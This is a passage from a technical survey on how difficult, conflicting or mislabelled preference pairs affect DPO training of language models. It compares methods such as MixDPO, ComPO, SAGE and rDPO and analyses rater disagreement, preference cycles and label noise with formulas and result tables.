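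The second explanation was that the hard pairs come from a different distribution, so switching to them abruptly makes the model forget what it learned from the easy ones. This is unlikely, because mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch did not help. The third was that the learning rate was unsuitable, but raising or lowering it neither prevented nor delayed the decline.

The examples that Gao and colleagues print support their conclusion less well. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance starts to decline, the labels look correct and the tasks need real skill, such as adding a 15-digit number to an 8-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. They describe the hardest pairs as likely mislabelled, unlike the rest of the data, or conceptually complex. In one, the prompt asks the model to punctuate a short title, and the rejected response does this while the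 preferred one adds a long description of a ferry route.

Some of the hardest pairs also contradict the easiest. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response is childish chatter full of giggling. In one of the three hardest, the preferred response gushes in a similar style and the rejected one is a plain "Yes." A model that has learned from the easy pairs to avoid this style will have a high loss on the hard one, however large the model is. Validation loss can't be used to tell whether a pair needs more skill or breaks a pattern in the rest of the data.

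### Does a larger model handle harder pairs?

The most direct evidence for a capacity limit comes from three sizes of Qwen2.5, trained on the Argilla pairs in order of difficulty. Gao and colleagues ran each model ten times, fitted a parabola to the win rates and took its peak as the best share of the data to use. The peak was at 64 per cent for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71 per cent for 7 billion and 81 per cent for 14 billion. If win rates declined past the peak only because of a fixed set of wrong labels, the peak should be at about the same place for every size, so this result suggests that part of the difficulty depends on the model.

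A second result supports the same conclusion. A 7-billion-parameter model benefited somewhat from a difficulty order calculated with a 3-billion-parameter model, but did better with an order calculated with the 7-billion model itself. Pairs that were hard for the larger models were usually hard for the smaller ones too.

The test is small, with one model family and one dataset. The hard pairs also always come last, so the test can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of longer training. A larger model might reach its peak later because it keeps improving for longer, or because it tolerates a few bad labels better.

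"Capacity" is also a misleading word for what Gao and colleagues measured, because a 3-billion-parameter model can almost certainly fit 7,000 pairs with enough training. Their experiment tests whether the rest of the data prepares the model to learn from a pair without getting worse at other things. The results are consistent with the claim that larger models can benefit from pairs that harm smaller ones, but they don't show whether the smaller models lack a skill or DPO makes poor use of the pairs.

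### Using SFT on pairs with similar ratings

Pang and colleagues consider a pair harder when there is a smaller gap between the ratings that a language model gave the two responses when the dataset was built. To check that the gap matters, they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on three UltraFeedback subsets of 5,000 pairs each. Training on pairs with larger gaps led to higher win rates, faster convergence and higher reward accuracy.

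Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs with larger gaps, in order from largest to smallest. It then applies SFT to the preferred responses in the remaining pairs. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the ratings and T is the length of the preferred response, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal L=\begin{cases}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}} & \text{if } s^+-s^-\ge\tau,\\[4pt] -\dfrac1T\log\pi(y^+\mid x) & \text{if } s^+-s^-<\tau.\end{cases}$$

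A threshold of τ = 0.5 sends 7,387 of about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs to SFT. This avoids likelihood displacement on those pairs, because SFT does not train the model to lower any response's likelihood.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as judge. It also includes other remedies for displacement that Pang and colleagues tried on the same data.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
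|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO with an added SFT term on every pair | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| DPOP | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| CHES filtering, keeping 50% of pairs | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| CHES filtering, keeping 90% of pairs | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |

MixDPO also had the highest length-controlled win rate on Mistral 7B, at 7.7 per cent against 5.1 for DPO and 3.9 for Selective DPO. Its advantage was less consistent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, where it scored 16.6 per cent on Llama, below ordinary DPO's 20.4.

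All the other displacement remedies did worse than ordinary DPO, so their settings may not have suited this test. CHES filtering, for example, had worked best when it kept at most 15 per cent of the pairs, far less than either share tested here. In one experiment, on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the Selective DPO baseline had a length-controlled win rate of 3.3 per cent, compared with 19.5 per cent for DPO, which looks more like a failed run than an effect of removing hard pairs.

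In a cleaner comparison, three models received the same DPO training on the easier pairs. One then continued with DPO on the hard pairs, another stopped, and the third switched to SFT on the hard pairs. Switching to SFT gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than stopping, with little loss in raw win rate. It also seems to protect other skills. Mistral scored 38.5 per cent on GSM8K both before preference training and after MixDPO, but 30.5 per cent after DPO.

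The benefit depends on which pairs go to SFT. Raising τ to 1 sent 18,653 pairs to SFT and cut Llama's length-controlled win rate to 6.5 per cent. At τ = 1.5, about half the dataset went to SFT and the win rate was 3.8 per cent, almost back to the level before DPO. In another test, the tenth of the data with the smallest gaps swapped places with the next tenth, and the win rate fell to 8.7 per cent, below ordinary DPO. If SFT were simply the right loss for ambiguous pairs, such a small change should not remove the whole gain.

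A more basic problem with treating MixDPO as an answer to Gao and colleagues is that SFT uses only the preferred response, so it discards the comparison. A model could learn useful facts and phrasing from that response and still be unable to tell why it is better than the rejected one. MixDPO's success shows that the hard pairs contain good text, but the preference itself may still be too difficult for the model to learn.

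### Searching for changes that help both responses

ComPO, the method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, does use the comparison in hard pairs, but without a preference loss. It treats a pair as hard, or "noisy", when the reference model gives the two responses nearly equal probabilities:

$$\big|\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)\big|\le 3.$$

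The developer first trains the model with DPO on all pairs except the hard ones. ComPO then makes 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the output layer and tests each one on the hard pairs. A change succeeds only if it makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected response less likely. ComPO adds the successful changes, subtracts the failed ones, and discards small entries in the total. If more than 20 per cent of the changes succeeded, it takes a step in the resulting direction. Under DPO, a step can make both responses less likely and still count as an improvement, as long as the margin between them grows.

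The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.7 | 24.1 | 4.1 | 32.6 |
| DPO without the hard pairs | 9.4 | 23.9 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| The same, then ComPO on 100 hard pairs | 11.7 | 26.2 | 5.4 | 35.8 |

Removing the hard pairs from DPO training changed the win rate by at most 0.3 points, so hard pairs, under this definition, neither help nor harm DPO much. The gain came from ComPO, which used only 100 of them. ComPO worked equally well on a Mistral model that had already trained on every pair with DPO, raising its win rate from 24.1 to 27.0 per cent. Running ComPO on 100 ordinary pairs would show whether the gain depends on the pairs being hard.

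The changes to individual pairs are tiny. In one Llama 3 8B Instruct trial, the log-probability of the preferred response rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and that of the rejected one fell from −47.410 to −47.520, so the margin grew by only 0.14 nats. A change of this size could not correct a pair with a reference error of 10 nats, and the definition excludes such pairs anyway. On one benchmark, Arena-Hard, Mistral Instruct's score fell from 14.4 to 10.5 per cent.

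### Confident errors in mathematics

In reasoning tasks, some researchers favour the pairs that Selective DPO would be likely to remove. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, argue that the most useful pairs are "stable confident errors", where the model is clearly wrong and a correction is unlikely to destabilise training. Let p be the probability that the current model implies for the correct preference. They define the pair's gradient utility as

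$$\mathrm{GU}=\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)+\epsilon}.$$

The numerator is the square of the loss's slope with respect to the margin. The denominator is the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes, plus a small constant ε. If ε is negligible, the utility is (1 − p)/p, which is 9 when p is 0.1, 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9.

Although the formula is meant to balance error against instability, for a single pair it always increases as p falls. Ranking pairs by this utility therefore gives exactly the same order as ranking them by loss. The method that Wu and colleagues test, SAGE, uses a slightly different score that adds the utilities of the two responses and divides by their total length in tokens, L. Without ε, this simplifies to

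$$s=\frac{e^{-r^+}+e^{\,r^-}}{L},\qquad r=\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

The score is high if the preferred response has become much less likely than under the reference model, or the rejected one much more likely. Pairs with short responses also score higher. At the start of training both rewards are zero, so only length affects the score, but SAGE keeps all the pairs at that stage. As training continues, it keeps only the highest-scoring pairs from each new pool, and the share it keeps shrinks to 40 per cent. The pools also contain more hard pairs over time.

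Wu and colleagues trained Qwen models on 4,134 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem. They used noise-contrastive alignment, a method related to DPO that scores each response separately. The table shows average accuracy (%) on eight math benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | All pairs | Random subset | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.5 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 37.5 |
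| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.1 | 46.0 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.1 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.8 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 71.8 |

Over five runs of the smallest model, SAGE averaged 37.3 per cent and training on all pairs averaged 36.1 per cent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Selecting pairs by their current loss gave 36.3 per cent in a single run, so much of SAGE's advantage seems to come from how it combines the two responses and corrects for length. In a more direct test, Wu and colleagues did find that curvature matters. They measured it in the model's parameters and found that the gradient spiked in 21 per cent of training steps on high-curvature pairs, compared with 5 per cent on low-curvature pairs that SAGE kept.

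They also found that rankings by utility changed a lot during training, with a correlation below 0.5 between early and late checkpoints. This is compatible with the stable learning order that Gao and colleagues found. If every run learns pair A at step 100 and pair B at step 500, the learning order is the same across runs, but the ranking by utility changes within each run because A's utility falls early and B's stays high until much later.

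Label quality is the most likely reason for the opposite advice about confident errors. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, and Wu and colleagues removed repeated prompts and pairs whose answers matched, so a high loss usually means the model is wrong. In chat data, it may mean the label is wrong or a matter of taste. FocalPO's results fit this explanation, since giving more weight to pairs the model ranked wrongly made chat models worse.

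Other work on tasks with clearer errors also favours harder pairs, though not always the hardest. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) describes a mathematics dataset of about 10,000 pairs, chosen so that the rejected solution is only moderately wrong. *DA-DPO* (2026) gives easy pairs less weight when training models that read images, and reports better results than with ordinary DPO or with deleting the easy pairs.

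### The quality of the preferred response

Selecting pairs by difficulty can also change how good the preferred responses are, which may matter more than the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on different pairings.

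| Preferred response | Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Second best | 33.6% |
| Best | Middle | 34.2% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Middle | Worst | 26.7% |
| Fourth best | Worst | 25.8% |

Using a much better rejected response lowered the model's score by about 3 points, while using a much worse preferred response lowered it by about 11. In a second experiment with other datasets, widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses without changing the preferred ones added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the preferred responses while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7. A filter that removes pairs with small gaps may therefore help partly because it removes mediocre preferred responses.

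Pan, Cai and colleagues also show that the choice between DPO and SFT can matter less than the dispute suggests. Suppose the preferred responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current model. When beta is small, DPO gives every pair a weight close to one half, so the average push against the rejected responses is proportional to

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

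The downward pushes cancel on average, which leaves roughly SFT on the preferred responses plus a weak KL penalty. SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses raised the model's win rate from 12.7 to 35.8 per cent, and this form of DPO raised it to 37.6.

SFT did much worse for Pang and colleagues. When they trained Llama 3 8B on all the preferred responses in UltraFeedback's standard pairs, its length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7 to 0.3 per cent. The two studies used different models, judges and data. Pan, Cai and colleagues chose the best of five responses, some of which came from newer models. SFT trains a model to imitate the responses it is given, so whether it works on hard pairs probably depends on how good those responses are.

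### Do the two sides mean the same pairs?

Researchers use at least five definitions of a hard pair, and some conflict. *P²-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing errors in models that read images, uses the reference margin, as ComPO does, but excludes the extremes as unsuitable and keeps the middle 95 per cent. It therefore probably keeps the pairs that ComPO sets aside as noisy.

| Source | A pair is hard when | What happens to it |
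|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A model trained on other pairs has a high loss on it | DPO leaves it out |
| Pang and colleagues | The two responses have similar ratings | SFT trains on the preferred response |
| ComPO | The reference model finds the responses about equally likely | Random changes to the output layer replace DPO |
| P²-DPO | The reference margin is extreme in either direction | Training leaves it out |
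| Wu and colleagues | The current model is confidently wrong | Training gives it priority |

*DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes models for reading scanned documents, cites Gao and colleagues for a rule that removes pairs in which both responses are poor. This is another criterion distinct from difficulty, since a model may easily learn to prefer the better of two poor responses.

Two invented pairs, with ratings out of 10 and a beta of 0.01, show how the two definitions of difficulty can conflict. In the first pair, the responses have ratings of 9 and 4, but training on other pairs moves the relative margin to −30. The pair is hard for Gao and colleagues because its validation loss is 0.854, and easy for Pang and colleagues because the ratings are far apart. In the second, both responses have a rating of 8 and the relative margin rises to 60, perhaps because the preferred response has a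 style that the dataset usually favours. This pair is easy for Gao and colleagues because its loss is 0.437, and hard for Pang and colleagues because the ratings are equal.

The two groups disagree about how often this happens. Gao and colleagues found that easy and hard pairs had heavily overlapping rating gaps, and concluded that the gap is a poor guide to difficulty. Pang and colleagues report a clear positive correlation between the rating gap and validation loss. They presumably mean that the two measures of difficulty agree, although a positive correlation would literally mean that pairs with larger gaps are harder.

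The Selective DPO and MixDPO results also don't directly contradict each other, because they involve very different numbers of pairs. Selective DPO removes about 30,000 UltraFeedback pairs, while MixDPO uses SFT on 7,387. Even if Selective DPO removes all 7,387, they are only about a quarter of the pairs it removes. When Pang and colleagues used SFT on about as many pairs as Selective DPO removes, the gain disappeared.

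### An experiment that could decide

A fair test would use one definition of difficulty, preferably validation loss, and a dataset in which several raters or a program have confirmed every label. Models of several sizes from one family would first train with DPO on the same easy pairs. Copies of each model would then take one of five routes for the same number of steps:

- more DPO on easy pairs
- DPO on the hard pairs
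- SFT on the preferred responses from the hard pairs
- SFT on equally good preferred responses from easy pairs
- training on the hard pairs with a loss that uses the comparison but protects the preferred response

The fifth route is necessary because SFT can't show whether the model can learn the preference. The test would also need to measure win rate and ranking accuracy on both the hard training pairs and similar new pairs. If small models fit the hard pairs but misrank similar new ones under every loss, while larger models get both right, the limit is the small models' ability to generalize. If a protective loss lets a small model rank the new pairs correctly without lowering its win rate, DPO was the problem. If SFT on easy pairs helps as much as SFT on hard ones, MixDPO's gain comes from extra training on good answers and has little to do with difficulty.

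## What does a model learn from pairs that contradict each other?

Checking every label would remove mistakes from a dataset, but contradictions could remain because careful people sometimes prefer different responses. Contradictory labels limit what training can achieve on a pair, even with a large model and a well-chosen loss.

### One pair with labels in both directions

Suppose ten people compare responses A and B to the same prompt, six choose A, and the dataset keeps all ten labels. Let p be the share of votes for A, and let q be the probability of A winning that the policy implies, σ(β × relative margin). A vote for A pushes the parameters toward A with strength 1 − q, and a vote for B pushes them back along the same line with strength q. The average push toward A is therefore

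$$p\,(1-q)-(1-p)\,q=p-q.$$

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for the expected DPO gradient in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*. The gradient is zero when the policy's implied preference matches the vote share, so training never drives that preference to certainty on a pair that divides its raters. The table shows this for a beta of 0.1.

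| Votes for A | Push at the start | Relative margin at the optimum (nats) | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 4.05 | 0.673 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 11.0 | 0.562 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 22.0 | 0.325 |
| 100% | 0.50 | No limit | 0 |

The optimal-margin formula implies that an even split in the labels leaves the reference model's ranking in place. A 60–40 split moves the margin by only 4.05 nats, so if the reference model favours the minority's choice by 5 nats, the majority's choice still ranks second. The loss on such a pair can fall by only 3 per cent, so in a training log it looks much like a pair the model is failing to learn.

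The model can keep moving even when the average push is zero. At an even split, each label still pushes with strength 0.5 in one direction or the other, so the ranking can drift back and forth with the order of the data.

When two groups label the same pair in opposite directions, raising the relative margin for one group lowers it for the other by the same amount. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports this pattern in DPO training on conflicting preferences, where the margins of majority pairs rose while those of minority pairs stayed negative and kept falling.

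Many datasets keep only the majority label, so a 60–40 vote looks unanimous. *VPO* (2024) instead trains toward a target probability that it estimates from the vote counts. With a uniform prior, this kind of estimate is (votes for A + 1)/(all votes + 2). A 3–1 vote gives a target of 0.67 and a 30–10 vote gives 0.74, because 40 votes are better evidence than 4.

### Cycles

Contradictions can also arise across several pairs. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time, and B to C 70 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model adds the log-odds, 0.8473 + 0.8473 = 1.6946, so it must predict that raters prefer A to C 84.5 per cent of the time. If raters instead prefer C to A 70 per cent of the time, their preferences form a cycle, and no set of rewards can reproduce all three preferences.

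When the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. Each pair has a clear majority and would gain 8.5 nats if it were alone in the dataset, but together they leave the reference model's ranking unchanged. If the A–B pair is four times as common as each of the others, the best fit predicts that A beats B 63 per cent of the time and puts C between them. This ranking matches the majority in the common pair but reverses it in the other two.

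Some preference models can represent cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes one, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the property it relies on, which is that the score for A against B is minus the score for B against A but need not be a difference between two rewards. For example, each response could be a unit vector in a plane, and the score of a pair could be the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second. If three vectors are 120 degrees apart, each score around the cycle is 0.866, and the sigmoid converts this to a 70 per cent probability that each response is preferred to the next.

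A better preference model doesn't solve this problem for the policy. A language model gives each response a single probability, and three probabilities can't be ordered in a cycle. At least one of the three pairs must therefore be wrong or tied when measured by ranking accuracy, whatever loss is used in training.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* built test data with cycles by combining UltraFeedback's ratings for different qualities, so that honesty might decide one comparison and helpfulness the next. The resulting datasets have only 216 to 363 examples, and they show how cycles can arise more than how common they are. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a project on Chinese reward models, had to handle cycles in real annotations. Different people compared overlapping sets of three responses, and an algorithm merged any responses that formed a cycle into a tie. Five responses per prompt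 allow ten pairs, but the finished benchmark has about seven, partly because of these ties.

### Correct labels that pull in opposite directions

Two pairs can work against each other even when their labels are correct and undisputed. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses a simplified policy in which each response has fixed features and training changes only a weight vector, v. The relative margin of a pair is v·δ, where δ is the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. A training step on one pair moves v along that pair's δ, so it changes another pair's margin in proportion to the inner product of their δs.

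Suppose the first feature is length and the second is how well the response fits the request. One user asks for a tutorial, and the preferred response is longer and fits better, so δ is (3, 1). Another asks for a one-line answer, and the preferred response is shorter and fits better, so δ is (−3, 1). A step on the tutorial pair adds 10 to its margin and subtracts 8 from the other pair's margin. Training on both pairs adds 2 to each margin, a fifth of what either pair would gain if trained on alone.

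If tutorial pairs are nine times as common, the one-line pair initially loses 62 units for every 82 that a tutorial pair gains. The one-line pair can recover only after the gradients on the common pairs have faded, when a large enough weight on the second feature can satisfy both pairs. If the model has no feature for how well a response fits the request, the two δs are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the result is the same as for one pair labeled in both directions.

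Mathematical reasoning is a more realistic case. A careful solution that uses a weak strategy may deserve to beat a careless one that uses a better strategy, but the label also teaches the model to favour the weak strategy. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calculates that with eight strategies and randomly chosen pairs, 75 per cent of updates give contradictory signals about which strategy is best. That probably overstates the conflict, because 75 per cent is simply the share of pairs that leave out the best strategy, and comparing the second-best with the third-best need not contradict anything. The paper's proposed remedy begins with a separate phase that compares only the best strategy with each of the others.

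There is also evidence that whole objectives can conflict only weakly. When Bhandari and colleagues trained a model on one preference objective and then another, the two objectives' gradients were almost perpendicular, with average angles between 88.4 and 90.4 degrees in all eight orderings. Direct opposition would have produced angles well above 90 degrees. Because these are averages, some individual pairs may have opposed each other while others reinforced each other.

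### Averaging over people with different preferences

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, ask what DPO learns when several groups of people each follow their own Bradley-Terry model. One natural goal is the policy that maximises the average reward across people, with the usual KL penalty. DPO doesn't find it. Given unlimited data, its implicit rewards put responses in the order of a quantity similar to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives:

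$$\mathrm{score}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y\succ y')\big].$$

Here P is the preference of a randomly chosen person, and D is the distribution of responses in the dataset, so the score depends on which alternatives the developer happened to sample.

In the example, two groups of equal size judge three responses. The last three columns show the scores when the third response makes up 2 per cent, 4 per cent or a third of the sampled responses. The other two responses split the rest equally.

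| Response | Reward, group 1 | Reward, group 2 | Average reward | Score at 2% | Score at 4% | Score at one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 50.05% | 50.20% | 52.4% |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 50.14% | 50.18% | 50.7% |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 45.3% | 45.4% | 46.8% |

The second response has the highest average reward and wins 50.2 per cent of direct comparisons with the first. Against the third response, however, the first wins 57.5 per cent of the time and the second only 52.0 per cent, because group 1 strongly dislikes the second. Every extra comparison with the third response therefore helps the first. Once the third makes up about 3.7 per cent of the samples, the first takes the lead, even though no one's preferences have changed and the third never comes close to winning.

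The lead is tiny at 4 per cent and would be lost in the noise of a real dataset, but at one third it is nearly 2 points. Shirali and colleagues examined how often this matters outside invented examples by estimating rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. The rates may differ for responses to prompts.

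The same rule can favour a response that nobody likes much. Suppose one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but DPO ranks medium first because a vote records which response someone chose but not how strongly they preferred it.

No method can recover the average reward from anonymous labels alone. If every group labels every pair, one solution is to train only on pairs where all the groups agree. A single group's odds of preferring one response to the other are the exponential of the difference in reward. The odds that all groups agree on that response, rather than all agreeing on the other, are therefore the exponential of the summed differences. In the example, the second response's reward minus the first's is −5 for one group and +6 for the other.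 These sum to 1, so unanimous votes favour the second response by a factor of 2.7, which is correct because its average reward is higher. But the groups agree in only 0.9 per cent of votes on that pair, so the method discards the other 99.1 per cent.

Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three groups, any direct loss like DPO's that reliably finds the right policy must ignore every vote that isn't unanimous. As an alternative, they propose training a separate reward model for each group, averaging the rewards and relabelling the data. They also tested the unanimous-only loss on Llama 3 8B, using HH-RLHF pairs relabelled by three simulated groups with different preferences about length. The trained model's preferences matched the average reward on 71.7 per cent of test pairs, compared with 67.4 per cent for DPO.

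Average reward is a debatable goal. In the Bradley-Terry model, larger reward differences mean more consistent choices, so averaging rewards gives more influence to people who choose consistently. Shirali and colleagues accept that how to combine preferences is a social question as well as a technical one.

### Is disagreement error?

A divided vote doesn't show why raters disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that very different situations can produce an even split.

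| Situation behind a 50–50 vote | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer on a repeat | People choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A and half always choose B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone finds the responses equal but has to choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people twice identifies lasting differences in preference, and allowing "no preference" identifies choices that would otherwise be forced. A developer can't identify either from anonymous forced-choice votes, however many they collect. The proof assumes that people break ties at random each time, but someone who always picks the first response when undecided would appear to have a stable preference.

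In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured disagreement in two datasets with several raters per pair. Raters preferred different responses in about 39 per cent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2's, excluding pairs where every preference was slight or a tie. They then examined samples of these pairs for likely causes, some of which overlap.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
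|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect taste or an unclear request. Even the last row covers mistakes in the responses, which raters may notice or weigh differently, rather than careless labelling. The published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so a developer who uses it sees much more agreement than there was among the raters.

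Raters with different training disagree less sharply. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public compared the same 209 pairs, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same answer on 70 per cent of the pairs and opposite answers on 4.5 per cent. On the remaining quarter, one group called the pair a tie and the other preferred one response.

People also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the same person rated very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 19.9 per cent of cases in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, and 35.7 per cent in PluriHarms, which collects ratings of how harmful prompts are. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

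The PluriHarms figure includes prompts that differed in meaning and deserved different ratings. For prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, the rate was 29 per cent. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts, because consistent raters tended to see more harm. The consistent raters were not necessarily right, since someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 will also look consistent.

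Training a reward model on every individual label doesn't teach it which new pairs will divide people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models based on Llama 3 8B, using either majority labels or every individual label. The model trained on every label was less confident overall, but its confidence didn't distinguish pairs people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. On MultiPref, it scored 0.44 at telling the two apart, where guessing scores 0.5. A model that predicted a spread of rewards for each response scored 0.62.

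Language models used as judges have the same weakness. With a commonly used prompt, the judge picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73.1 per cent of the pairs annotators agreed on. A model can therefore raise its win rate by adopting one side of a genuine disagreement.

### Learning from wrong labels

Some labels really are wrong. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, a true vote share p becomes

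$$\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

The majority stays the same as long as ε is below one half, but the signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove an error bound with the inverse of this factor:

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac dn}\right),$$

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. To keep the bound the same, 10 per cent wrong labels requires about 1.6 times as much data, 30 per cent requires 6.3 times, and 40 per cent requires 25 times. The proof covers a simplified policy, similar to the one with fixed features, and assumes that the developer knows ε.

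The bound applies to their loss, rDPO, which corrects for the flips on average:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(y^+,y^-)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal L(y^-,y^+)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The second term is the DPO loss with the label reversed. An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds that term instead of subtracting it and leaves out the denominator. This amounts to assuming that a share ε of voters disagreed with every label, so the push stops when q reaches 1 − ε. Under rDPO, the push continues however large the margin becomes. With ε at 0.3, its weight starts at 1.25 and never falls below 0.75. The correction works on average over many labels, but when a pair's only label is wrong, rDPO keeps pushing the wrong way.

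Both methods treat all pairs alike. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu introduced a method that gives each label a weight from 1 (trusted) through 0.5 (ignored) to 0 (reversed). Labels that match the trained model's preference keep a weight of 1, and the weight falls as the model more strongly prefers the other response. In October 2026 they reported tests on Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and randomly flipped labels. The table shows win rates (%) against a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. PLC-DPO also estimates which individual labels are wrong.

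| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Reliability weighting removed the damage from flipped labels, but probably not by finding most of them. It flagged only about 30 per cent of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged had not been flipped. It also beat DPO when there were no flips. Some of the gain may come simply from giving less weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. FocalPO improved chat models by doing this.

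There is a limit to what any method can learn from one label. Even if the true preference is known, the lowest possible error in deciding whether a label is flipped is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}},$$

where d is beta times the true relative margin and flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand. With a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 10 nats, the error is 27 per cent. A method that trusts the model over the label also can't tell a slip from a sincere minority view. The experiment used only random flips, so it doesn't show what reliability weighting does to people who disagree with the majority.

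### Remove conflicting pairs or keep them?

After GPT-4o compared every pair of responses to each prompt, Wen and colleagues used a reward model trained on human labels to remove conflicting comparisons until no cycles remained. The remaining comparisons give a reward model consistent data to fit. The earlier label-flipping control suggests that wrong labels aren't the main reason hard pairs do harm, but it doesn't test whether removing conflicts helps.

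Vu and colleagues argue for keeping pairs on which objectives conflict, such as a pair where one response is more helpful and the other is safer. They trained three models on three datasets, choosing which pairs to label and for which objective. Excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine settings, though only slightly on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. Conflicting pairs made up 50 to 60 per cent of the pairs their method chose from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and safety, and 58 to 80 per cent of those it chose from HelpSteer, which has five objectives.

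Their explanation is that the policy can't agree with both sides of a conflict, so at least one objective always gives a nonzero gradient. That doesn't guarantee useful learning, because the gradients can cancel. If one objective favours A with a probability of 0.9 and another with 0.1, both gradients are nonzero when q is 0.5, but they add up to zero. The experiment is better evidence than the proof, but it has limits too. Each label covered only one objective, so a pair could count as conflicting without two opposite labels being used in training. Reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores.

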